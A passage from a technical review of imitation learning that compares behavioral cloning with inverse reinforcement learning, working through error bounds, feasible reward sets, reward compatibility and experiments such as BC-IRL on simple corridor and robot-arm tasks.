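The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the problem. An estimator that compares the probabilities of whole runs under pairs of policies, and limits how much any one run can count, keeps the ratio constant. In the example above, one impossible run would no longer disqualify policy A. But the estimator must search over pairs of policies and compute a product of H ratios for each comparison, which is impractical for large classes. For one simple family of sequence models, Rohatgi and colleagues showed that, under a standard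 cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep the ratio constant.

Experiments by Song and colleagues suggest that this matters in robotics. Their learner sees only images, while its expert sees the full state. In simulated walking tasks with episodes of 50 to 450 steps and rewards scaled for length, cloning's loss grew strongly with the episode length H, and DAgger's grew less. They contrast this with the flat results that Foster and colleagues found in similar tasks, and conclude that a poor fit between learner and expert may matter more than a shortage of data.

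The kart experiment from the previous section probably belongs here too, since a linear controller working from a tiny image is unlikely to reproduce a person's steering exactly. Foster and colleagues add that experiments favouring online methods typically did not separate the effect of the loss function from the effect of the labels.

A poor fit can't explain every advantage of online learning. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, point to language models that learn better from labels on their own outputs even when teacher and student share the same architecture. They attribute this to the teacher's errors, which violate the assumption of a clean expert.

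### Rounding continuous actions

The theorem counts exact disagreements, so it needs a finite list of actions. Many robot-control models create one by rounding, for instance by dividing the range of each motor command into bins and predicting the bin. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) analyses the error this introduces. If bins are 0.1 wide and the robot always executes the middle value, each command is off by up to 0.05, however many demonstrations there are.

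For a deterministic expert and rewards of up to 1 per step, Cao and Xie proved a bound with three parts. The first is the familiar H ln(|Π|/δ)/n. The second grows with H times the rounding error and its effect on the state. The third can grow with H², but it disappears if the expert's actions change slowly enough from one state to the next. The proof requires stable dynamics, so that the robot stays close to the expert's path despite small errors in its commands. Stability alone is not enough, since Simchowitz and colleagues found exponential error growth in stable systems too. Cao and Xie therefore also assume that every policy in the learner's class is smooth, meaning that its actions in two nearby states rarely differ by more than a few times the rounding error.

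The method of rounding also matters. Bins keep similar commands similar, but a learned code can turn some commands into very different ones even if its average error on the expert's data is tiny. Cao and Xie constructed a stable task in which a robot using such a code loses a fixed amount of reward per step, even with unlimited demonstrations, because small rounding errors lead it into states where the code works badly. They also proved that on some tasks, any offline method that fits each step using only the data up to that step has a loss of at least order H(1/n + ε_q), where ε_q is the largest rounding error. More demonstrations reduce only the 1/n term.

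### Changed starts and changed dynamics

All these bounds compare the learner with the expert in the task the expert demonstrated, with the same starting distribution and dynamics. In the corridor task, a learner that always goes has ρ = 0 and loses nothing, whichever door it would choose in the side room. The bound no longer applies if someone starts the learner in the side room, which changes the starting distribution, or bricks up the corridor, which changes the dynamics. Zhang and colleagues note a similar limit in continuous control, where a good fit to the expert's runs guarantees agreement only near those runs.

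Within the original task, the guarantee holds for every reward function whose total stays between 0 and R, because the learner never uses the reward. Someone who only wants the expert's behaviour doesn't have to work out the expert's goal. But swapping the rewards behind the two doors would leave the demonstrations, and therefore the cloned policy, unchanged.

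## The case for learning a reward and planning with it

Suppose that in the three-state task, C has an exit to B, but no demonstration includes C. A learner that knows how every action changes the state and has inferred that the expert wants to be in B can still plan what to do in C. Leaving earns a reward on every remaining step and staying earns nothing, so the learner leaves at once and loses 1 unit, whereas a learner trained by behavioral cloning could lose 99.

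The main argument for IRL as a method of imitation is that demonstrations show which states the expert seeks out, and a planner can find a route back to those states from ones that no demonstration contains. This argument works only when such a route exists. In the corridor task, neither door leads back to the corridor, so a learner in the side room would need to know the rewards behind the doors.

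### Matching the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, that a learner with nearly the expert's feature averages does nearly as well whatever the reward weights w, has a short proof. Let φ(s) list k known features of a state, each between 0 and 1, and let μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] be the discounted averages under a policy π, whose value is then w·μ(π). If μ(π) lies within a distance ε of the expert's averages μ_E, then

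|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because the length of w is at most 1 by assumption. The expert doesn't have to be optimal.

In the corridor task, each of the four endings can have its own feature. The expert's discounted average is 0.729 for the corridor and 0 for the rest. A learner that turns in 1% of runs and then picks a door at random averages about 0.722 for the corridor and 0.0045 for each door, so the distance between its averages and the expert's is 0.0097. The vector of true weights (1 for taking, 1.5 for the corridor, 1 and −1 for the doors) has a length of about 2.3, so the loss is at most 2.3 × 0.0097, or 0.022. The actual loss is 0.011.

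Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a policy with nearly the right averages as follows:

1. It starts with any policy and computes that policy's feature averages.
2. It finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, it stops.
4. Otherwise it plans the best policy for those weights, computes the new averages and returns to step 2.

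Some mixture of the resulting policies, with one drawn at random at the start of each run, then has averages within ε of the expert's. This takes at most on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) rounds, apart from a logarithmic factor. The learner also has to estimate μ_E from demonstrations, and 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × ln(2k/δ) of them are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. For 10 features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and an ε of a tenth of the largest possible return, that is about 12,000 demonstrations.

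Far fewer demonstrations can be enough in practice. In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng's program imitated five driving styles, including hitting as many cars as possible, from one two-minute demonstration each. The learned reward weights mostly made sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. But for a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, the program gave collisions a small positive weight.

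In a second test, on a grid of 128 × 128 cells, the algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations to come close to the expert's performance than a learner that copied the expert in recorded states and acted at random elsewhere. Some of this advantage came from prior knowledge, since the planner had the exact dynamics and the features divided the grid into the same 64 regions as the true reward.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

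Many different mixtures of policies can match the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this by choosing the distribution over paths that matches the expert's averages and is otherwise as random as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives

P(path) = exp(θ·f(path))/Z,

where f(path) is the sum of the features along the path, θ holds the reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program finds θ by repeating three steps:

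1. Working backwards from the end of the run, it adds up the exponentiated rewards of all paths that start with each action. This gives a probability for each action in each state.
2. Working forwards from the start, it computes how often a learner with these probabilities would visit each state.
3. It adds to θ a multiple of the expert's average features minus the learner's. The weight of a feature rises if the expert meets it more often than the learner does, and falls otherwise.

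The first two steps are planning and the third is the reward update. The corridor task has four possible paths, so each has a probability of 25% when all weights are 0. The expert always goes down the corridor, so with a step size of 1, the first update adds 0.75 to the corridor's weight and subtracts 0.25 from each of the others. The probability of going down the corridor rises to 48%, and to 65% after a second update. The two doors' weights stay equal because the expert uses neither door and the learner uses both equally often.

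The Boltzmann-rational model from the first section assigns probabilities to individual actions rather than whole paths, which can change the results. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of a driver with three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. Their model, which assigns probabilities to paths, gives each route one third. The action-based model gives the separate route one half and the other two one quarter each, although the driver has no reason to prefer the separate route.

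They tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with a road network of over 300,000 segments and only 22 features, such as road type and left turns. On 7,403 test trips, the predicted route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's. The best version of the action-based model reached 77.7%, and choosing the fastest route reached 72.4%. The differences are modest, but the method used one set of weights for every destination. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a much larger application in Google Maps, which used 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. Route planning suits IRL because the map already shows where each turn leads.

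The path formula is only an approximation when actions have random outcomes. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles random outcomes properly. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

### Adversarial imitation

Solving a planning problem after every reward update is slow in large tasks. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) avoids this by training two networks together, a discriminator and a policy. The discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's states and actions from the learner's. The policy improves by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for states and actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

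The goal is to match the expert's occupancy measure ρ, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the objective as

minimise D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π),

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two measures are equal, H(π) is the randomness of the policy (not the episode length), and λ sets how much that randomness counts. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same average for every feature of states and actions, so nobody has to choose the features in advance. But once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator can only guess, and it gives the same score to everything they both do. That score is no longer a useful description of what the expert wants.

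Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, use a similar learned reward to plan while the robot acts. They first clone a policy and run it. They then train two models on the demonstrations and these runs, including the policy's mistakes. A world model predicts the effects of actions, and a reward model scores states by how closely they resemble the expert's. When the robot acts, the cloned policy proposes the next few actions, and a planner tests corrections to them in the world model. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan and plans again.

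On 12 manipulation tasks, this system did consistently better than policies cloned from the same demonstrations. Cloning still did worse even with five to ten times as many demonstrations. This result supports the claim that a system can learn to recover through planning, without human corrections, but the planner also had extra practice on the task.

The planner's model has to be accurate off the expert's path too. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) points out that a cautious planner may never gather data on the dynamics it would need to recover. The paper proposes adding a second policy that explores during training and shares its data with the main policy's world model. With the same amount of interaction, this improved imitation and robustness in simulated control tasks.

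### What the learner needs besides demonstrations

All these methods need to know the dynamics or to practise in the environment. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) compares three kinds of imitation by what they require and by their worst-case loss. Here H is again the episode length and u is recoverability.

| What the learner matches | Acts in the environment | Queries the expert | Loss, up to constants |
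|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the expert's states, as in cloning | No | No | εH² |
| Total rewards, as in IRL and GAIL | Yes | No | εH |
| Actions in the learner's states, as in DAgger | Yes | Yes | εuH |

The error ε is defined differently in each row, so the table doesn't imply that the same policy loses less under another method. In the three-state task without an exit, the learner that errs in A one time in ten disagrees with the expert on only 0.1% of the expert's steps. But it earns an average of 0.891 per step while the expert earns 0.99, and that gap of 0.099 over 100 steps gives the full loss of 9.9. Swamy and colleagues therefore describe matching rewards as a harder problem with a stronger guarantee. The learner has to reduce a larger error, but that error includes everything that happens after a mistake.

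### How much known dynamics help

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks with |S| states, episodes of H steps, rewards of up to 1 per step, and an expert whose policy may change from step to step. If the learner doesn't know the dynamics, every method has a worst-case loss of at least order |S|H²/N after N demonstrations, even if it can query the expert during N episodes of its own. If the learner knows the dynamics and the expert is deterministic, the loss falls to order |S|H^(3/2)/N. For H = 100, this is a tenth of the loss with unknown dynamics, ignoring constants.

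Their algorithm, MIMIC-MD, divides the demonstrations into two halves. It copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. To choose actions in the other states, it uses the runs in the second half that pass through a state missing from the first. It selects the policy that would visit states and actions with the same frequencies in such runs, calculating a policy's frequencies from the known dynamics. Maximum likelihood alone can't make this choice, because the likelihood doesn't depend on what a policy does in unrecorded states.

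Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, proved that H^(3/2) is the best possible dependence on episode length in this setting once there are at least three states. They also found that assuming an optimal expert, as much of IRL does, can help. In three-state tasks with a reward only at the end, a learner that knows the dynamics and observes an optimal expert can achieve a loss of order 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors, whatever the episode length. If the expert may be suboptimal, no method can guarantee better than order √H/N. Assuming an optimal expert doesn't improve the worst case when the dynamics are unknown.

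These gains are relative to cloning with a separate policy for each step. Foster and colleagues showed that cloning with shared parameters can already avoid the factor H², so knowing the dynamics may help such a learner less.

### Faster rates in 2026

Earlier analyses of IRL guaranteed only that the error shrinks like 1/√n with n demonstrations, so cutting the error to a tenth requires a hundred times the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a rate of 1/n for a form of maximum-entropy IRL. This rate applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the learner's distribution over runs differs from the expert's, after subtracting the divergence that would remain even with the best available reward. The squared error in the reward weights shrinks at the same rate.

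The theorem assumes that the learner can plan in the true environment, that the rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, and that different weights always lead to different behaviour. The strength of the preference for randomness must also stay fixed. The expert doesn't have to fit the model exactly or visit every state often.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also showed that with deterministic dynamics, this form of IRL is equivalent to maximum-likelihood cloning restricted to policies that some reward in the class would produce. With d features and an expert that fits the model, the error is of order d/n, the same as for cloning with an equally simple class of policies. IRL therefore has the advantage when the expert's reward is simple but its policy is hard to describe directly. The taxi data are a plausible example, since 22 weights determine choices at intersections across the city.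 Cloning is the better choice when the policy is simple and no reward in the class reproduces it.

In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a rate of 1/K + 1/N for adversarial imitation, where K is the number of practice episodes and N is the number of demonstrations. The rate holds even when the expert is stochastic and the dynamics are unknown. Their algorithm penalises both large rewards and policies that stray from a reference policy. The proof assumes that the function classes have limited complexity and can represent the values that arise during planning.

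But the bound applies to an objective that includes both penalties, not to the plain difference in reward between expert and learner. Weakening the penalties brings this objective closer to the plain difference but increases the constants in the bound. For the plain difference, the worst-case rate can still be 1/√N when the expert is stochastic. Zhou and colleagues also note that imitation doesn't always require interaction, since offline cloning can succeed without it.

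### When the environment changes

Like the bounds for cloning, these performance guarantees hold only in the environment where the expert gave its demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's bound holds for any weights, but the expert's averages, μ_E, depend on its starting states and dynamics. A change in either can change those averages, and the old demonstrations then no longer provide the right averages to match.

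If someone bricks up the corridor, a learner can still plan with the reward it has inferred, but these bounds do not limit its loss. The maximum-entropy learner above gave equal weights to taking and to both doors, so its reward does not favor taking over the −1 door. Under the expert's reward, choosing that door yields 1.9 less than taking.

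## The case that demonstrations leave the reward open in unvisited states

The expert in the corridor task never turns, so a learner that infers a reward has no data on the two doors but still has to give them some value. On the sceptical view, if the demonstrations do not determine those values, inverse reinforcement learning only replaces a guess about which door to use with a guess about what lies behind each door.

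### Swapping the doors

Let t be the reward for taking, c the reward at the end of the corridor, and a and b the rewards behind the two doors. Going is the best first action when

0.729c ≥ t and 0.729c ≥ 0.9 × max(a, b).

The expert's reward, with t = 1, c = 1.5, a = 1 and b = −1, satisfies both inequalities. So does the reward that swaps the values of the two doors, with a = −1 and b = 1. Under either reward, turning is worth 0.9 and going is worth 1.09. Both rewards predict exactly the same demonstrations, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish between them.

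A planner with the swapped reward acts optimally in the original task, because it chooses to go. If someone puts it in the side room, it picks the −1 door and scores 2 less than the expert. A cloned learner that picked a door at random would score only 1 less on average, so planning with a wrong reward can be worse than having no reward.

The swap is only one of many possibilities. With t and c at their true values, each door can be worth anything up to 1.215, with no lower limit. Suppose the learner settles on 1.2 for both doors, which makes turning worth 1.08. If someone then blocks the corridor, the learner turns, while the expert would take. The learner makes this mistake in the start state even though every demonstration covers that state, because the value of an action there depends on later rewards.

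### Two definitions of a feasible reward

Ng and Russell's condition for a feasible reward contains an inequality for every state, including the side room. To write the side room's inequality, the learner must know which door the expert would choose there. If it knew the expert would choose the first door, it could require a ≥ b and rule out the swapped reward.

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) argue that this is an unrealistic target for a learner with a fixed dataset. They compare two definitions of the feasible reward set for a deterministic expert. The older definition, which Metelli and colleagues proposed in 2021, requires the expert's action to be optimal in every state. The newer one requires only that the expert's policy earn the highest possible return from the starting states. Their theory assumes fixed-length, undiscounted episodes, but the same distinction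 applies in the corridor task.

The newer definition also amounts to a set of inequalities. In each state the expert reaches, its action must be at least as good as any other, for every possible way of acting in the states it doesn't reach. For example, the definition rejects a reward with a = 3 and b = −1, because an agent could turn and use the first door for 2.7, so going is not optimal. If the learner instead assumed that the expert would use the second door, turning would seem to be worth −0.9 and the reward would pass.

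The newer set contains every reward in the older one, plus rewards, such as the swapped one, that lead to wrong predictions of the expert's actions only in states the expert never reaches. Lazzati and colleagues consider those states irrelevant because a policy that acts like the expert never reaches them either. That is true for imitation in the same task, but the states do matter for learning the expert's preferences or when the learner starts in the side room.

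### When the dynamics are only partly known

Even the newer set depends on where every action leads, and a fixed dataset may not include every action. Lazzati and colleagues therefore assume two datasets, one of the expert's demonstrations and one of runs by a behavioural policy, which may try actions that the expert avoids. If some actions are still missing, many transition functions fit the data.

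The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under all of these transition functions, and the super-feasible set contains those that do so under at least one. The newer feasible set always lies between them, and Lazzati and colleagues proved that no other learnable sets bound it more tightly.

Suppose a learner in the corridor task knows all the dynamics except where turning leads. The table compares four rewards. Its two feasible sets use the true dynamics, and the older set also uses the fact that the expert would choose the +1 door.

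| Reward | Older feasible set | Newer feasible set | Sub-feasible set | Super-feasible set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's true reward | In | In | Out | In |
| The same, with the doors swapped | Out | In | Out | In |
| The same, with 5 behind the +1 door | Out | Out | Out | In |
| The same, with an extra −1 for turning | In | In | In | In |

The sub-feasible set wrongly excludes the true reward because, as far as the learner knows, turning could lead straight to the last step of the corridor, which would make turning worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, more than going. The super-feasible set wrongly includes the reward with 5 behind a door because turning could also end the run with no reward and leave the side room out of reach. In general, every reward in the sub-feasible set is feasible and every feasible reward is in the super-feasible set, but both sets can differ from the feasible set.

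If the behavioural data cover every action in every state, both sets equal the newer feasible set. The learner still can't tell which door the expert prefers, because that set also contains the swapped reward.

The sub-feasible set becomes much less useful if the only data are a deterministic expert's demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues proved that every reward function in the set must then assign the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state, a result they call a "bitter lesson". This is because an action missing from the data might lead to the same next state as the expert's action, and then only the immediate reward can make the expert's action better. In the corridor task, taking gives a reward of 1 at once and going gives nothing at first, so the sub-feasible set excludes the true reward however many demonstrations there are. A reward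 function that always favours the expert's next action is close to a cloned policy, and it loses the main advantage of IRL, which is explaining why an expert gives up something now for something better later.

### How much data the two sets need

Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms for estimating these sets, IRLO and PIRLO. IRLO estimates the transition probabilities from the behavioural data and treats the estimates as correct wherever it has data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of behavioural runs it needs is at most of the order of

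H³Z × ln(1/δ) × (ln(1/δ) + S_max)/ε²,

plus enough runs to see every action that the behavioural policy ever takes. Here Z is the number of combinations of state, action and time step that the behavioural policy covers, S_max is the largest number of states it covers at any one step, ε is the allowed error in the estimated sets, and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

The number of expert demonstrations needed does not depend on ε, because one visit to a state is enough to show what a deterministic expert does there. If the expert reaches its rarest state in 1% of runs and δ = 0.05, about 300 demonstrations are enough, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

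With limited data, IRLO's estimates can err in either direction, so its sub-feasible set may include an infeasible reward. PIRLO prevents this with high probability by considering all the transition functions close to the estimated one. It keeps a reward in the sub-feasible set only if the expert's action, at its lowest value under these functions, is at least as good as every alternative at its highest. It excludes a reward from the super-feasible set only if the expert's action, at its highest value, is worse than some alternative at its lowest.

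This protection adds a term that grows with H⁶/ε² to the data requirement. When H = 100, H⁶ is 10¹². These are upper limits, and Lazzati and colleagues have no matching lower limit to show that so much data is necessary. PIRLO can also check the output of other IRL methods, since it sorts rewards into feasible, infeasible and undecided. Lazzati and colleagues demonstrated this on highway driving data with rewards that people can interpret.

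### Scoring rewards by how well they explain the expert

A feasible set treats a nearly correct reward in the same way as an absurd one. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, replace this yes-or-no test with a score, the return that the expert gives up if a given reward is the true one:

score(r) = J*(r) − J(expert; r),

where J* is the highest return any policy can earn. A feasible reward scores 0. For an expert that is not quite optimal, the score instead measures how far its loss lies outside a range given in advance.

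In their example, an expert eats a muffin when it could have had a cake or a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup scores 0.01, while a reward of 1 for the cake and 0 for the other two scores 1. Neither reward is in the feasible set, although the first clearly explains the expert's choice better.

The score also makes large problems more manageable. Consider a one-step task with S equally likely states, in which action 1 gives reward θ in every state and action 2 gives 0. Every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible if the expert always takes action 1, but only θ = 0 is feasible if it takes action 2 in even one state. To find the exact feasible set, a learner must therefore check the expert's action in all S states, even though θ is the only unknown. The score hardly changes, because at θ = 1 an expert that takes action 2 in one state out of a million loses only a millionth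 of a unit of expected reward.

Lazzati and colleagues use this in an algorithm called CATY-IRL, which first explores the environment without a reward. When someone supplies a candidate reward, the algorithm uses its exploration data to estimate the best possible return and the demonstrations to estimate the expert's return. It accepts the reward if the difference is below a chosen threshold. When the dynamics and rewards are linear in d known features, it needs at most on the order of H³d/ε² demonstrations and H⁵d²/ε² exploration runs, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ. Neither bound grows with the number of states.

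An offline learner can't always compute the score, since the best possible return may depend on actions missing from its data. Lazzati and colleagues therefore give each reward a best and a worst score over all the dynamics that fit the data. In the corridor task, if the data don't show where turning leads, the true reward has a best score of 0 and a worst score of 1.35 − 1.09, or about 0.26. The sub-feasible set consists of the rewards whose worst score is 0, and the super-feasible set consists of those whose best score is 0.

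A learner that accepts worst scores of up to 0.3 would no longer exclude the true reward, but it would also accept a reward with 1.3 behind the +1 door, which is infeasible under the true dynamics. And the swapped reward gets the same scores as the true one. Similarly, in the muffin example, if the cake is worth 0 and the soup 1, the score is still 0.01, yet a planner would now choose the soup. Compatibility measures how well a reward explains the expert's choices, so it can't determine what to choose in situations the expert never faced.

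### Choosing an action when many rewards fit

Most reward-learning methods choose one reward that fits and plan as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose looking at all the rewards that fit and choosing the action, policy or prediction x with the smallest worst-case loss:

minimise over x the maximum over feasible r of L(r, x),

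where L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x when r is the true reward. They call the resulting worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task in hand.

Suppose that someone puts the learner in the side room and that each door is worth between −1 and 1. Committing to either door risks a loss of 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other rule does better in the worst case. This bound doesn't reveal which door is better, and it depends on the assumed range. The demonstrations put no lower limit on the doors' values, so without the range the worst-case loss would be infinite.

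Lazzati and Metelli also developed Rob-ReL, an algorithm that predicts how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest preferences consistent with the data and returns their midpoint. In one example, a simulated person called Alice assigns values to three kinds of object on a road, and the algorithm predicts how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. Six pieces of evidence, including one demonstration, were consistent with any preference from −0.62 to 1.02. This range includes zero, so the evidence didn't establish which policy Alice preferred. The algorithm returned 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, and the true value was 0.39. A method that relied on an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

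Minimising the worst case can make a learner too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prefer to minimise the average loss over the feasible rewards. The learner can do this by planning with the average of those rewards, called the centroid. The average depends on how much weight each reward gets before the learner sees any demonstrations, so this approach requires a prior.

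Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior over rewards favours some policies over others. In the corridor task, for instance, if only the four endings carry a reward, and each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, turning is the best first action about 51% of the time, taking about 29% and going about 20%. Turning has an advantage because the agent can then choose the better of two doors. Lazzati and Metelli instead construct priors that make every policy equally likely.

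Their correction removes an unintended bias, but it adds no information about the doors. Any prior that treats the two doors alike will still give them the same average value after demonstrations that never reach them. To choose between the doors better than chance, the learner needs a prior that distinguishes between them, and someone has to justify that prior.

### Assumptions that could fill the gap

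Defenders of IRL can reply that real rewards are not arbitrary, so a learner can often make a sensible guess, for example by preferring simple rewards. In the corridor task, Ng and Russell's preference for small rewards in few states would favour a reward at the end of the corridor and zero behind both doors. This fits the demonstrations and would be a reasonable guess if most unvisited states were neutral. But experts also avoid states because they are bad, and the rule would then be wrong about the states that matter most.

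*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers experts that choose at random in the way maximum-entropy IRL assumes. For these experts, a formula gives every reward that fits a fully known policy, and the paper's method selects a simple one, using sparsity or low rank to favour rewards made from few distinct components. This helps with the ambiguity that remains even when every state is seen. But the formula contains the expert's action probabilities in every state, so the method still needs a way to supply them for states without data. Kang describes an older solution from economics that also needs these probabilities. It fixes the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, such as the known cost of replacing a bus engine.

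Another option is to add evidence about what the expert would not want. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) selects a reward from the feasible set by maximising the difference in return between the demonstrators and a baseline policy known to be much worse. If the baseline in the corridor task always turns and uses the −1 door, this rule gives that door a low value, which points the learner to the other one. If the baseline acts uniformly at random, which the paper suggests when no natural baseline is available, it uses both doors equally often. The rule then lowers the value of both doors and can't distinguish between them.

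Other agents can also supply the missing data. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations from many agents with different rewards in the same environment. The method is meant for cases such as commuters who must find new routes when a train line closes, but who have each travelled on only part of the network. It describes each agent by its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two actions. Each agent's log-odds are assumed to be a weighted sum of a few patterns that all the agents share.

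Suppose agents A and B share a single pattern, and the log-odds for taking rather than going are −1 for A and −2 for B. B's log-odds must then be twice A's in every state. If A's log-odds for the +1 door are 2, B's are 4, so A chooses that door 88% of the time and B would choose it 98% of the time. The learner can infer this even if it has no recordings of B in the side room.

Tran and colleagues proved that as the data grow, this approach can recover an agent's reward even in states where the data never show that agent. The proof requires that the agents who visit each state together reveal all the shared patterns there. It also assumes that in each state, a weighted average of the rewards, with known weights, has a known value. This assumption plays a similar role to the anchor action.

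The conclusion about B depends heavily on the number of patterns. If the agents' attitudes to taking and to the doors can vary separately, B might prefer the −1 door, and its choices in the start state wouldn't reveal this. Tran and colleagues point out that their assumption is testable because it concerns choice probabilities rather than hidden rewards. For B, though, such a test can use only states where B's choices were recorded. The theorem also requires every agent to take every action with some minimum probability, so it doesn't cover the deterministic expert in the corridor task.

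## Tests of learned rewards in states without demonstrations

A reward can fit the demonstrations while giving the two doors in the side room almost any values. The values a method learns for them therefore come from its built-in assumptions, such as the shape of its neural network or a preference for small rewards. Experiments can test whether those assumptions suit a particular task. The usual design is to learn a reward from demonstrations in one setting, freeze it, train a new policy with it in another setting, and score that policy with the true reward, which the learner had no access to.

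### Rewards that guide a new policy

In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first used a task in which a point must move to the centre of a plane. They gave the learner four demonstrations of five steps each. Maximum-entropy methods produced an X-shaped reward, high along the four demonstrated paths and uniformly low everywhere else. This reward is enough for imitation because it separates the expert's states from the learner's, but it does not indicate which way a policy should move if it starts between the arms of the X.

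BC-IRL instead judges a reward by the policy that results from training on it. It repeats two levels of update:

1. The policy, with parameters θ, practises in the environment and takes one step towards a higher learned reward. If ψ stands for the parameters of the reward, the new policy is θ′ = θ + α∇J(θ; ψ), where J is the expected return under the learned reward and α is the step size.
2. The program compares the new policy's actions with the expert's in the recorded states, using the cloning loss L = average of (π_θ′(s) − a)². It then calculates how a small change in ψ would have changed θ′, and through θ′ the loss, and moves ψ in the direction that reduces L.

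The cloning loss trains the policy only indirectly, by changing the reward. During training, the policy visits states without demonstrations, and the rewards it receives there affect its next update. The cloning loss therefore also adjusts the reward in those states, based on how that reward changes the policy's behaviour in states with demonstrations.

In the corridor task, this would give a learner some information about the side room but none about which door is better. If the policy starts by using both doors equally often, lowering the reward behind either door makes the next policy turn less often, which brings it closer to the expert. Both rewards therefore fall by the same amount on average.

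In the plane, BC-IRL learned a reward that increases steadily towards the centre from every side. Szot and colleagues then trained new policies for 5 million steps from starting points that did not overlap with the old ones. The final squared distance from the goal averaged 0.04 with the BC-IRL reward, 0.36 with exact maximum-entropy IRL and 0.53 with AIRL, an adversarial method that builds a reward into its discriminator. Each method had only three training runs, and the results for the two older methods varied widely between runs.

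With three times as much practice, the AIRL policy also got close to the goal, at a distance of 0.08. Its reward already had a peak in nearly the right place, but the flat region around the X made the peak hard to find. The test therefore measures how easily a policy can learn from a reward, not whether the reward is correct. Hand-written rewards can also be correct but hard to learn from. In a version of the task with an obstacle, the policy got no closer to the goal when a hand-written reward was given only for reaching it, although that reward describes the task exactly. The BC-IRL reward worked better, and a hand-written reward for each reduction in distance to the goal worked better still.

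The bowl is an improvement for getting the robot to the goal, but it may be misleading as a description of what the expert values, since an expert that cares only about arriving gets nothing from being close. Part of the bowl may work like potential shaping, which speeds up learning without describing a preference.

In the obstacle task, BC-IRL's final reward worked poorly for training new policies. The policy trained alongside the reward ended at a squared distance of 0.08, but a new policy trained on the final reward reached only 0.62 from the same starting points and 0.79 from new ones. Exact maximum-entropy IRL reached 0.83 from the new starting points, so BC-IRL had lost almost all of its advantage. A reward that changes during training can lead a policy to the goal in stages, but its final version may not be enough to train a policy from scratch.

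### Reaching for goals outside the training region

Szot and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had 20 steps to bring its hand within 10 cm of a target. The 100 demonstrations had targets inside a cube with sides of 20 cm. The tests used larger cubes that contained the original one and had sides of 25, 40 and 55 cm. The original cube fills about 5% of the largest one.

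| What the learner kept from training | 25 cm | 40 cm | 55 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL reward, with a new policy | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL reward, with a new policy | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL policy, without further training | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL policy, without further training | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| GAIL policy, without further training | 88% | 58% | 37% |
| Cloned policy, without further training | 86% | 56% | 35% |

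In the hardest test, policies trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded more than twice as often as those trained on AIRL's. The result was about the same, 78% against 34%, when the researchers removed the training region from the test, so familiar targets don't explain the difference. But in the 40 cm test the AIRL reward also worked well, and new policies trained on either reward far outperformed the policies that received no further training. Some of the advantage over cloning comes from practice, since the new policies trained on the test targets. Practice alone was not enough in the 55 cm cube, where a new policy trained on the AIRL reward did no better than the old AIRL policy.

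More demonstrations from the same small cube made little difference. With five demonstrations instead of 100, success in the hardest test was 69% for BC-IRL and 42% for AIRL. One would expect this if the problem is where the data lie, because extra demonstrations inside the cube add no information about the space outside it.

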